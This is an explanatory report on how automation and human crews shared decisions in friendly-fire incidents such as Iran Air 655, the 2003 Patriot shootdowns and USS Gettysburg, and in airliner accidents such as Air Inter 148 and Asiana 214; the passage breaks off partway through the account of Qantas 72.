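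After that, almost nobody reconsidered what the aircraft was. One officer jumped up and called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. The Vincennes crew radioed repeated warnings and took the lack of reply as evidence of hostility. But Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, who was climbing and talking to two sets of controllers, was probably not listening to the civilian emergency frequency. The warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. The crew also pointed the ship's fire-control radar at the aircraft, a threat that a fighter's crew might notice but that airliners normally have no equipment to detect.

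The reported descent is harder to explain. Once the aircraft was within about 28 kilometres, the sailor coordinating the air picture called out updates in every gap on an internal voice circuit, and was shouting by the end. The sailor reported that the aircraft was descending, although the altitude on the sailor's own console was rising. Fogarty suggested that the sailor might have swapped range and altitude, or that listeners had confused the two. Navy medical officers proposed "scenario fulfillment", in which someone under stress unconsciously distorts the evidence to fit what they expect. The officer advising Rogers on air defence passed the report on without checking the console in front of him. He explained that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable.

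Several of the crew remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes do record that altitude, but 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreck was falling towards the sea.

Fogarty judged that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers "might not have engaged" if he had relied on its data alone. The usual summary, that the machine was right and the people were wrong, is based on this finding. It is fair for the radar and the main computer but not for the indicator that produced the F-14 identification, which was also part of the ship's equipment. The large screens that Rogers watched could not display altitude, so to see whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read a number on a smaller console and compare it with an earlier one. Fogarty recommended adding an option to display altitude on the large screens and a way to make the indicator follow the selected track.

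His superiors disagreed about how much the errors had mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought Rogers would probably have fired anyway, because even without the F-14 label the track would have remained an "assumed hostile" that was approaching and did not answer. If Crowe was right, correct data would probably not have saved the airliner, because it had to prove itself harmless and had no practical way to do so.

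The frigate USS Sides, 33 kilometres away and without Aegis, was tracking the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft no threat because it would pass clear of his ship, was not sending out radar signals, and would be poorly suited to attacking ships even if it was an F-14. Some of his crew were shouting that it was an airliner. The crew of Sides had an easier judgement to make because their ship was neither in the gunfight nor in the aircraft's path, but someone could still have concluded from the evidence available at the time that the aircraft was not a fighter.

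The crew's beliefs also shaped the first public account. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Crowe had described an aircraft diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its usual air corridor. Fogarty found that it was flying more slowly, climbing and inside the corridor. Crist gave the air-defence officer a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense ordered it withdrawn on Crowe's advice.

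### Why Patriot had an automatic mode

Fifteen years later, during the invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. This time the computer misclassified the aircraft, and the crews had little time, information or training to help them question it.

Patriot's semi-automatic mode was only slightly more automated than the Hawk missile system before it. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of the automatic mode, which fires unless an operator stops it, came from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, where there was little friendly traffic and a mistaken launch was a tolerable risk. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft of every kind.

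Army guidance in 1984 was therefore not to use the automatic mode. That changed when the Army added ballistic missiles to Patriot's targets. Crews first faced them in the 1991 Gulf War, and switched to automatic because engaging a missile involves more steps than a person can carry out in time. They shot down no friendly aircraft in that war, although Hawley heard anecdotes of near misses. The Army came out of the war trusting the system, and then cut its crews' training and experience. Hawley mainly criticises the mode for being nearly all-or-nothing, with few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence an engagement already under way.

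### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile destroyed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew. The Tornado was the second of a pair and was at 17,938 feet, having just begun its descent. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry.

The battery's computer had classed the descending jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on a radar's signals, so the crew saw a symbol on their screen for a missile that threatened them. The computer identified such missiles by their flight profile and the absence of a friendly transponder reply. Its criteria covered models from all over the world, but the inquiry thought they should have been much narrower, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

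The battery's crew queried the Tornado's transponder and got no reply. The transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit, so the aircrew did not know they needed to follow the procedure for returning without a working transponder. A reply to the encrypted query would have prevented the classification. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted this as a contributing cause, but a transponder without power might not have answered that query either.

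Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the battery could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Its operators were newly trained, according to FlightGlobal, and their unit had successfully fired at a real Iraqi missile the day before. The Army had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They followed that training, and a person approved the launch.

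According to the Ministry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, puts the time from classification to destruction at three minutes. The longer figure includes the missile's flight, but that would explain only part of the gap. The difference matters because the inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed if the crew had waited. Anyone who believed the symbol would have found it hard to wait. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that American investigators found no negligence and called the shot "perceived self-defense".

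### The F/A-18

Commanders then wanted targets checked again before any launch. They kept the batteries in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but put the launchers on standby, so that the computer could choose a target but not fire at it. This arrangement failed on 2 April near Karbala in central Iraq.

In Hawley's account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system classified as a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant the batteries to prepare, but the computer was in automatic mode and only the standby setting was preventing a launch. The first launcher to come ready fired. Near the predicted meeting point, the interceptor switched on its seeker, searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

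Central Command instead concluded that two batteries and a command centre had each mistaken the jet itself for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each unit's report made the others more confident, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. Central Command did not explain how a radar could confuse an aircraft with a much faster missile.

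Hawley, who worked on the Army's human-factors study of the shootdowns, has an answer to that. In Hawley's version, the supposed order to launch was an order to make the launchers ready, which had the effect of launching a missile. If interference was responsible, it could have affected both radars, so agreement between the two batteries was poor evidence. The accounts also differ on punishment. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, who had not aborted the missile in flight, but a Central Command spokeswoman told the Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both may be true, since the board only made a recommendation.

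In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the radar (Bertuccelli, 2004). Nobody was hurt.

### Two in eleven, and two in 41,000

Patriot fired on 11 targets during the invasion, and two of them (18 per cent) were friendly aircraft. The other nine were ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. The board counted eight of those engagements as successes and one as a probable success, and the missiles did no damage. The 18 per cent figure alone does not show how well Patriot could tell friend from foe, because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

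Wrongly firing on friendly aircraft twice in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of one in 20,500. Those two mistakes were still a large share of the engagements, because there were only nine genuine missiles to shoot at. With the same nine missiles, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 450,000 flights to reduce the share of mistaken engagements to one in a hundred.

The rate per sortie is a rough measure because some flights never came near a Patriot, while others passed several of the 60 or so batteries, so the board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions. But the arithmetic shows why a design suited to heavy missile attack did badly in a war with few missiles and many friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been 0.2 per cent of all engagements.

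The board identified three shortfalls. First, encrypted transponder identification had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and its operators were trained to trust the software. The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control of the system's major actions, which would require new software, displays and training.

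The Army added checks on engagement decisions and now teaches operators how to question a classification. Hawley, writing in 2017, was only partly reassured, because similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became expert. He argues that a poorly trained crew turns a supervised system into a fully automatic one in practice.

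### Phalanx

With Phalanx, which does not identify its targets, the safety of friendly ships and aircraft depends on when the crew lets it fire.

In February 1991, off Kuwait, Iraq launched a missile towards the battleship USS Missouri. Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective strips meant to draw missiles away. A few kilometres off, the crew of the frigate USS Jarrett had put its Phalanx gun in automatic mode, which allowed it to fire by itself. The gun fired in the direction of the chaff, and four rounds hit Missouri, though nobody died. The usual explanation is that the gun targeted the chaff, which is a little odd because chaff drifts with the wind and the gun's computer is supposed to discard slow objects. Whatever the target was, the gun had no rule to protect a friendly ship behind it.

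An exercise in 1989 had already exposed that weakness. The amphibious ship USS El Paso fired its Phalanx at a target drone and hit it. The drone was no longer dangerous, but as it fell towards the sea it was still a moving object that passed the computer's tests, so the gun engaged it again. Rounds struck the bridge of USS Iwo Jima and killed an officer.

In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 Intruder was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yugiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx gun hit the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. Their only protection had been the timing of the gunnery officer's order to fire, and investigators concluded that the officer gave it while the aircraft was still within the gun's range.

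### USS Gettysburg

At about 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired a missile at a US Navy F/A-18 that was approaching to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman. The pilot assumed the missile was aimed at a Houthi drone. When it turned towards the jet, both crew members ejected, and rescuers picked them up. A second F/A-18 was about a minute behind the first, and its crew watched another missile leave the cruiser and curve towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind.

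The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* summarises the main findings of the investigation the Navy released in December 2025. The Houthis had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night, and the cruiser's crew mistook the returning jet for one of the missiles. The cruiser's transponder equipment had been failing intermittently, sometimes showing old replies or not matching replies to tracks. The sailors on watch did not know it was out of action. The radio network that ships and aircraft use to share positions had dropped out repeatedly in the preceding hours. The cruiser had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

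People also contributed. Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and had taken no part in planning that night's strikes on Yemen. During the engagement, the crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The investigators held the captain responsible and called the decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent". The Navy replaced him a little over a month after the incident.

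Automation contributed to a mistaken picture of the situation, and a person acted on it. Nothing in the reported findings suggests that the cruiser fired under an automatic doctrine statement. Navy officials said the transponder fault was a software problem found across the fleet, and that they had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. Other cruisers and destroyers in the Red Sea had been using software with the same weakness.

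Early accounts of such losses can be wrong about the kind of weapon. Three American F-15E fighters that went down over Kuwait in March 2026 were first reported as shot down by Kuwaiti air defences, and later as shot down by a Kuwaiti pilot. These losses are therefore poor evidence about automated ground defences.

### Would more automation have helped?

The causes were machine errors, human errors, and miscommunication between people and machines. Most of the cases involved more than one of these.

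| Case | Machine error | Human error | Misunderstanding between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655 | None in the main track data | Reported a descent that was not happening and did not check it | The transponder indicator was not listening to the selected aircraft |
| Tornado | Classed an aircraft as a missile | Set over-broad criteria and sent a battery to war half-connected | The crew treated a match of flight profiles as an identification |
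| F/A-18, 2003 (Hawley's account) | Created a track for a missile that did not exist | Accepted the track | An order to prepare became an order to fire |
| USS Missouri | Fired at chaff, on the usual explanation | Left the gun on automatic with a friendly ship in the line of fire | Unclear |
| A-6 Intruder | None, since the gun does not identify targets | Ordered fire too early | The gun could not tell the tow aircraft from the target |
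| F/A-18, 2024 | Transponder and network faults | Fired on poor information | The watch did not know that identification had failed |

Vincennes is the best argument for taking people out of the decision, because the computer had the right altitude while the crew had the wrong one. But whether automatic fire would have spared the airliner depends on the rule for firing. A doctrine statement written for sea-skimming missiles would not have triggered fire on an aircraft at 12,000 feet. One written for hostile aircraft closing within 37 kilometres could well have done so, since operators had entered the track as an F-14. The system would then have fired sooner than Rogers, who had announced that he would shoot at that distance but waited another minute and a half.

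More automation would not have helped in the Tornado's case. The crew accepted the computer's conclusion, so a battery without them would also have fired, probably earlier, with less chance for the aircraft's changing path to correct the mistake. Whether semi-automatic mode would have saved the F/A-18 pilot over Iraq depends on which account is right. If Hawley's is, it probably would have, because the director had not yet decided to fire. If Central Command's account is right, the people involved were already convinced, and one more request for approval would have made little difference.

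There is a stronger case for automating identification and its display while leaving the launch to a person. Aegis could have shown Rogers that the aircraft was climbing. The RAF asked for a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's transponder failed, and for a check of every aircraft's transponder after take-off. With a similar alert, the watch aboard Gettysburg would have known that a missing friendly reply meant nothing. These measures give people better information for a decision, but only help if they have time to use it.

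More human control can also lead to deaths. Hawley still supports near-autonomous operation against a mass of incoming ballistic missiles, because operators could not keep up if they insisted on approving every shot. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that, so the order in effect removed Patriot from the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot had been protecting.

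## How much of an airline flight runs on goals the crew sets?

For nearly all of a flight, an airliner's computers hold target values that the crew, the airline and air traffic controllers supply. People usually have minutes or hours to notice a bad target, whereas a warship's crew has seconds. Flying this way is very safe, but it has led to a distinct kind of accident, in which the pilots are mistaken about which target the computers are holding.

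### Three layers of control

At the lowest layer, the autopilot controls the aircraft's attitude, meaning how far the nose points up or down and how far the wings bank. It does this with a feedback loop that moves the control surfaces. Early autopilots did little more.

Each autopilot mode turns a target into an attitude. If the crew has selected 10,000 feet and the aircraft sinks to 9,900, the altitude mode commands a gentle climb and the autopilot raises the nose slightly. The mode reduces the climb as the aircraft nears 10,000 feet. Other modes hold a heading, a vertical speed in feet per minute or a flight path angle in degrees.

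Speed is more complicated because it depends on both the engines and the angle of the nose. In some modes, an autothrottle adjusts the engines to hold the speed while the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to follow a path. In others, the engines stay at a fixed setting and the autopilot controls the speed by changing the angle of the nose, lowering the nose to go faster. Pilots choose modes and targets on a panel below the windscreen, and their main displays show which modes are active.

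The top layer is the flight management computer, which stores the route as a list of points and holds a model of the aircraft's performance. It calculates a path and speed for each part of the flight and sends them to the modes as targets. A pilot can intervene at any layer by editing the route, turning a knob on the panel or switching the autopilot off.

Pilots select automated features independently, so these layers do not form a single scale from less automation to more. A pilot may fly by hand with the autothrottle on, for example, or leave the autopilot on and move the thrust levers by hand. For this reason, *Flightpath Management* (2022), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance to airlines on how crews should control an aircraft's path and speed, advises against defining rigid levels of automation.

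### From the gate to the runway

| Stage | What the crew sets | What the machine chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Before departure | Route, weights, cruising altitude, cost index | Speeds, and predictions of fuel and arrival time |
| Take-off | Flaps and thrust setting, then flies by hand | Small engine adjustments |
| Climb | The altitude that controllers have cleared | Attitude, thrust and climb speed |
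| Cruise | Changes of route or altitude | Speed, thrust and a recommended altitude |
| Descent | A lower cleared altitude, and any speed the controllers require | Where to start down, and the path |
| Approach | The approach to fly, flaps and wheels | Attitude and thrust needed to follow the radio beams |
| Automatic landing | Whether to continue, and how hard to brake | When to raise the nose and cut the thrust |

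The crew keeps changing these instructions. If a controller orders a turn to separate two aircraft, the pilot dials in a heading, which replaces the stored route until the pilot selects the route again. The altitude set on the panel also acts as a limit. Even if the computer has calculated the ideal place to begin the descent, the aircraft will fly past it at cruising height unless the crew has set a lower altitude.

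On most landings the pilot switches off the autopilot during the approach and lands by hand, but in thick fog the crew can let the autopilot land the aircraft. It follows one radio beam along the runway's centreline and another down the slope to the runway. At roughly 50 feet above the ground, measured by a radio altimeter, it raises the nose to soften the touchdown while the autothrottle closes the throttles. After touchdown it steers along the centreline. British European Airways made the first automatic landing with fare-paying passengers in 1965, and airlines now treat the procedure as routine in poor visibility. It requires suitable equipment on the ground and in the aircraft, a trained crew and moderate winds. Controllers must also keep other aircraft clear of the beams, which slows traffic, so crews have little reason to land automatically on a clear day.

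The FAA's guidance describes hand flying as a "small portion" of total flight time, usually only takeoff and landing. If a pilot hand-flies the first three and last four minutes, that is about 6 per cent of a two-hour flight and 1 per cent of a ten-hour flight. Airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring systems, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US transport department's inspector general.

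### The price of a minute

Like a ship's route planner, the flight management computer chooses speeds by minimising a cost function that weighs fuel against time. The airline sets the weight with one number, the cost index. Roberson (2007), in *Fuel Conservation Strategies*, an article by a Boeing pilot, gives the definition:

cost index = cost of time (dollars per hour) ÷ cost of fuel (cents per pound)

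Airbus instead divides the cost of a minute by the cost of a kilogram of fuel. The result is the number of kilograms of fuel that a minute is worth, which makes the total easy to write down:

trip cost, in kilograms of fuel = fuel burned + cost index × minutes flown

On an illustrative trip of 1,000 nautical miles, flying at 460 knots instead of 440 cuts the time from 136.4 minutes to 130.4 and raises the fuel burned from 5,000 kilograms to 5,200.

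| Cost index (kg per minute) | Trip cost at 440 knots | Trip cost at 460 knots | Cheaper speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 440 |
| 20 | 7,727 | 7,809 | 440 |
| 50 | 11,818 | 11,722 | 460 |

The faster flight burns 200 more kilograms of fuel to save 5.9 minutes, so it saves money only if a minute is worth more than about 34 kilograms of fuel. With fuel at 80 cents a kilogram, that is $27 a minute. In Boeing's units, the threshold is about 45. Jeppesen's *Your Aircraft Are Not Flying at Maximum Fuel Efficiency* points out that the manufacturers use different units. If an airline mistakenly copied the figure 34 from its Airbus fleet to its Boeings, the Boeings would fly as though a minute were worth only 26 kilograms.

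A real flight computer compares a range of speeds. Roberson gives results for a typical Boeing 757 flight. A cost index of zero, which minimises fuel, produces a cruise at 0.778 times the speed of sound. An index of 70 raises that to 0.794, and the maximum of 9,999 raises it to 0.847, the fastest the aircraft may fly. The maximum setting also lowers the recommended altitude from 31,000 feet to 26,000. Whatever the index, the 757's computer will not by itself plan a descent faster than 334 knots, which is 16 knots below the maximum operating speed.

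The airline's office calculates the cost index, and the crew types it in. Crew wages and maintenance count towards the cost of time only if they rise with each hour flown, so an airline with mostly fixed costs should use a low index. Roberson describes one airline that flew its 737s at indices of 30 and 45 when 12 was best. Lowering the index would have added one to three minutes to a typical 1,000-mile trip. Together with a similar change for its MD-80s, the airline stood to save $4 million to $5 million a year. The savings depended on fuel prices and wages at the time, but a badly chosen index can waste money for years without anything seeming wrong in the cockpit.

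### Air Inter 148: the wrong unit

Mode confusion is an operator's mistaken belief about which automatic mode is active and what it will do. It is the most likely reason Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain near Strasbourg on the night of 20 January 1992, killing 87 of the 96 people aboard. The FAA's *Airbus A320-111* summarises the French inquiry.

The crew had planned to approach one runway using radio beams for both direction and slope. Because that would have meant a delay, they accepted a different approach in which they had to set the descent themselves. A controller gave them a series of headings, which the captain flew using the autopilot's heading mode. The planned descent angle was 3.3 degrees, or about 800 feet per minute at approach speed, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The aircraft instead descended at 3,300 feet per minute.

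On the A320, pilots set flight path angle and vertical speed with the same knob, and either value appeared in the same window. An angle of 3.3 degrees down appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute as "-33". One button switched between two pairs of modes, either heading with vertical speed or track with flight path angle. A crew that had been following headings would therefore be in vertical speed mode unless someone pressed the button. The aircraft did show the active mode near the number.

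The aircraft descended from 5,000 feet and struck the ground about 45 seconds later, at an altitude of 2,620 feet. About 30 seconds into the descent, the captain said they needed to watch their descent. The aircraft was then about 1,000 feet above the ground, and he probably still had time to pull up. At almost the same moment, the first officer said they were nearly lined up with the runway, and both pilots had been concentrating on lining up. An automatic voice called out "two hundred" feet just before impact.

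The inquiry called a mode error or a wrongly set value "quite probable" and a fault in the panel "very improbable", but it could not prove either. It also blamed poor communication between the two pilots, who had never flown together. Both were new to the A320. The captain had 162 hours on the type and the copilot had 61, according to the official report published by the French accident investigation bureau, BEA.

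Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system, an alarm that sounds when an aircraft is about to fly into terrain. Early versions had given too many false alarms in trials in the 1970s, and France did not require them. The United States did require them, and crashes of this kind there had fallen from an average of 2.8 a year to none in most years.

The inquiry recommended making the display in the panel's window unambiguous and also showing the target value on the pilots' main displays, according to an extract hosted by the FAA (2022). Airbus later added two zeros, so the same vertical speed now reads "-3300". This small change addressed the most likely cause better than asking pilots to be more careful would have.

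### Asiana 214: a speed nobody was holding

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777 from Seoul, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people aboard died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the approach in *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*.

Visibility was good and the crew was approaching by eye. A controller had asked them to maintain 180 knots until five miles from the runway, and they managed the descent badly and ended up too high. To get down faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change, in which the aircraft climbs or descends to the altitude set on the panel, adjusting its pitch to hold the speed. The crew had set that altitude to 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing, and the aircraft was already below it, so it began to climb.

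The pilot switched the autopilot off and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, which leaves the levers where the pilot puts them. The pilot then pushed the nose down to reach the runway. The automation was no longer controlling the speed, so the pilots had to, but none of the three in the cockpit had noticed the change. The pilot flying had not announced selecting flight level change, according to *Operational Factors*, a set of slides from the NTSB's investigation.

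At 500 feet the speed was 137 knots, which was the target, but it was falling quickly. The engines were still at idle and the aircraft was sinking at 1,200 feet per minute instead of about 700. Asiana's rules required a stable approach by that height, so the crew should have abandoned the landing. According to preliminary data in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 777-28EER HL7742, Saturday 6 July 2013*, the aircraft was at 500 feet 34 seconds before impact and had slowed to 118 knots by 200 feet.

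The crew took no action for most of those 34 seconds. A low-speed alert sounded about 11 seconds before impact, according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, an article in an aviation trade magazine. AeroInside's *Asiana B772 at San Francisco on Jul 6th 2013* reports that, according to a first readout of the cockpit recording, someone called out the speed seven seconds before impact and there was a call to abandon the landing 1.5 seconds before impact. Jet engines take several seconds to build up thrust from idle, so that last call came too late.

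Asiana's procedures contained an accidental safeguard. Pilots on a visual approach were supposed to turn off both flight directors, the displays that show where to point the nose, before turning one back on. With both off, the autothrottle would have gone back to controlling speed, but the crew never had both off at the same time.

| | Air Inter 148 | Asiana 214 |
|---|---|---|
| Mode the pilots probably assumed | Flight path angle | Autothrottle holding the speed |
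| Mode that was active | Vertical speed (quite probably) | HOLD |
| Result | A descent four times too steep | Speed 19 knots too low at 200 feet |
| Time available | About 45 seconds from the start of the descent | 34 seconds from 500 feet |
| First spoken concern | About 15 seconds before impact | 7 seconds before impact |

The NTSB blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, failing to monitor the speed and abandoning the landing too late. It listed fatigue, poor training and the complexity of the automatic systems, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately, as contributing factors. Mode confusion was only part of the cause. The speed was displayed throughout, and a pilot who checked it regularly would have had time to add power, though pilots have less reason to check when they trust the autothrottle to hold the speed.

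### What the regulator found about automation and flying skill

Neither accident surprised the people who study cockpits. In 1996 the FAA had published a critical report on how crews interact with automation, and a joint group of regulators, companies and researchers updated it in PARC/CAST (2013). The group reviewed accidents, incidents and records of normal flights from around the world. It credited automatic systems with contributing significantly to the lowest accident rate in the history of commercial aviation. It also found that pilots sometimes rely on these systems too much and hesitate to intervene, that mode confusion persists, and that crews still make mistakes when programming the flight management computer.

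The group also found weaknesses in manual flying. Pilots had trouble recovering from stalls, managing speed and height together, and handling the aircraft just after the automation disengaged, as happened on Air France 447 in 2009. Controllers can add to the difficulty by changing an instruction when the crew is busy, which had happened before both of the accidents above. The group wanted better training immediately and, in the longer term, cockpits with fewer and simpler modes that show pilots more clearly when a mode changes.

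Most of this evidence comes from flights on which something went wrong. The group noted that few sources record when pilots prevent an accident, although it found that they often do and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. The data can therefore show that automation causes certain errors, but they are a poor guide to whether two pilots with less automation would have done better.

The 2022 guidance is the FAA's main response on manual flying, and the FAA still listed it as active in October 2025. It does not bind airlines. It recommends that they encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and possibly entire flights, depending on weather, traffic, fatigue and experience. It warns against quotas, such as ten hours a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. For training, it suggests a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out,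 without flight directors, autothrust or help from controllers. This is a harder version of the approach that the Asiana crew failed to fly safely.

The FAA calls fading manual skill a "potential vulnerability" and writes that limited practice "may contribute" to it. It is more definite about data entry, citing an industry report in which pilots failed to notice 44 per cent of the errors in a sample. Hand flying would not correct those errors, so the guidance also asks the two pilots to check each other's entries.

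### Plans for fewer pilots

That check depends on having two pilots in the cockpit. European rules require two on any airliner with jet engines or more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed relaxing this rule in two steps. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot would fly alone for part of the cruise while the other slept. In single-pilot operations, one pilot would fly alone for the whole flight. Airbus has already tested an A350 that taxied, took off and landed by itself. A photograph in FLYER's *EASA report undermines single pilot airline ops... for now* shows two pilots' hands hovering over the controls during the testing.

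The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned Dutch and German research centres to study whether the first step could be as safe as current practice. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated". They used a survey, interviews, a review of earlier research, and experiments in A320 and A350 simulators in which one pilot was away from the cockpit for 150 minutes at a time.

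Much of the difficulty is the time it takes the second pilot to return to duty after resting. People think poorly just after waking, and earlier studies suggest this can last for up to 35 minutes. Under present rules, pilots may nap in their seats for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The simulator trials imposed a 15-minute recovery period, which most participants found hard to stick to during an emergency. If an engine fails in cruise during that period, the pilot at the controls has to deal with it alone, with nobody to catch a mistake. In one trial, the lone pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the error was discovered only when the other pilot returned.

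Illness is another risk. In one earlier simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to realise that a colleague was incapacitated. Cameras and heart-rate sensors cannot yet match that, especially when the pilot is only partly impaired. A lone pilot also has to stay strapped in for the whole period, although the average time between pilots' toilet breaks is just over two hours.

Some headlines overstated these findings. The manufacturers did not share details of all the systems they plan to use, so the researchers could not test whether those systems would solve the problems. The researchers also found no measurable loss of performance in crews whose second pilot had just woken up, although few pilots took part. The proposal was meant to reduce the number of pilots on long flights, but the researchers expected little saving unless regulators also relaxed the limits on working hours.

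In January 2025, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had moved its decision on reduced-crew operations from 2027 to 2030. In June, EASA paused the work. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what the agency wants in the cockpit before it reconsiders, including systems to manage workload, monitor the pilot's health and provide automatic backups. EASA described single-pilot airliners as "not foreseeable in the next decade", according to AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025). Airbus responded that, for the foreseeable future, flying needs "a well-rested and competent human pilot in command", which does not commit the company to keeping a second pilot.

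The pilots' federation IFALPA has cited the study's conclusion in arguing to the UN's aviation body that automation cannot make up for a missing pilot. Unions for cabin crew, controllers, engineers and ground staff joined the pilots' campaign in December 2026, according to the ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. The unions have jobs at stake, just as the manufacturers have sales at stake, but the unions' argument about cross-checking matches the study's findings.

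The United States has meanwhile tightened its rules for some much smaller aircraft. In September 2026 the FAA withdrew a 40-year-old exemption that let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets, a change that affects about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, 2026, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*). It did so because of fatal accidents and widespread breaches of the exemption's conditions (*FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets*, 2026). Those jets have far less automation than a new airliner would, so their record is weak evidence about the manufacturers' plans. EASA is preparing specific requirements for artificial intelligence in cockpits (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*), but its decision on reduced crews is not due until 2030.

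## When does an aircraft act against or ahead of its pilot?

An autopilot holds targets the crew has chosen, but aircraft also carry systems that act without a command from the crew, or against one. Some enforce limits, for example to prevent a stall. Others are triggered by another aircraft, a mountainside or an unresponsive pilot. Most have a good safety record. The exception is the first version of MCAS, software on the Boeing 737 MAX that contributed to two crashes in which 346 people died.

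### Limits in fly-by-wire airliners

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The software can therefore block a command. Airbus has built its airliners this way since the A320 entered service in 1988.

The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Lift grows with this angle until the air no longer follows the wing's upper surface and the wing stalls. Vanes on the fuselage measure the angle. If it passes a threshold, the computers move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail, to push the nose down. The pilot can therefore hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft.

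Airbus argues that its stall protection helps most in an emergency. A pilot who suddenly sees a hillside can pull the stick all the way back and get nearly all the lift the wing can provide, without judging where the stall begins. When an A320 lost both engines and came down on the Hudson River in January 2009, American investigators found that the protection had let the captain pull fully back at low speed without stalling. The software also reduced the effect of his last attempt to raise the nose, so the aircraft hit the water harder.

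Boeing chose differently for the 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner. As a 777 nears a stall, the control column becomes heavier and then shakes, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still go past the limit. Boeing reasoned that designers cannot foresee every emergency, so the pilot should have final authority. Which design is safer depends on whether faulty data or pilot error is the more common danger. Both kinds of aircraft crash too rarely for accident records to answer that question.

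### Qantas 72: a stall that was not happening

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when its computers pushed the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was nowhere near stalling. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset 154 km west of Learmonth, WA* (2011) explains how the computers came to act on false data.

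The A330 has three units that supply air data, including the angle of attack. One of them had begun to send brief false values, probably because it was attaching the label for one quantity to the number for another. The flight computers had rules for this:

1. Normally they used the average of the first two angle-of-attack values.
2. If either of those differed too much from the middle value of the three, they ignored new readings for 1.2 seconds and kept using the last good one.
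3. If the difference lasted more than one second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
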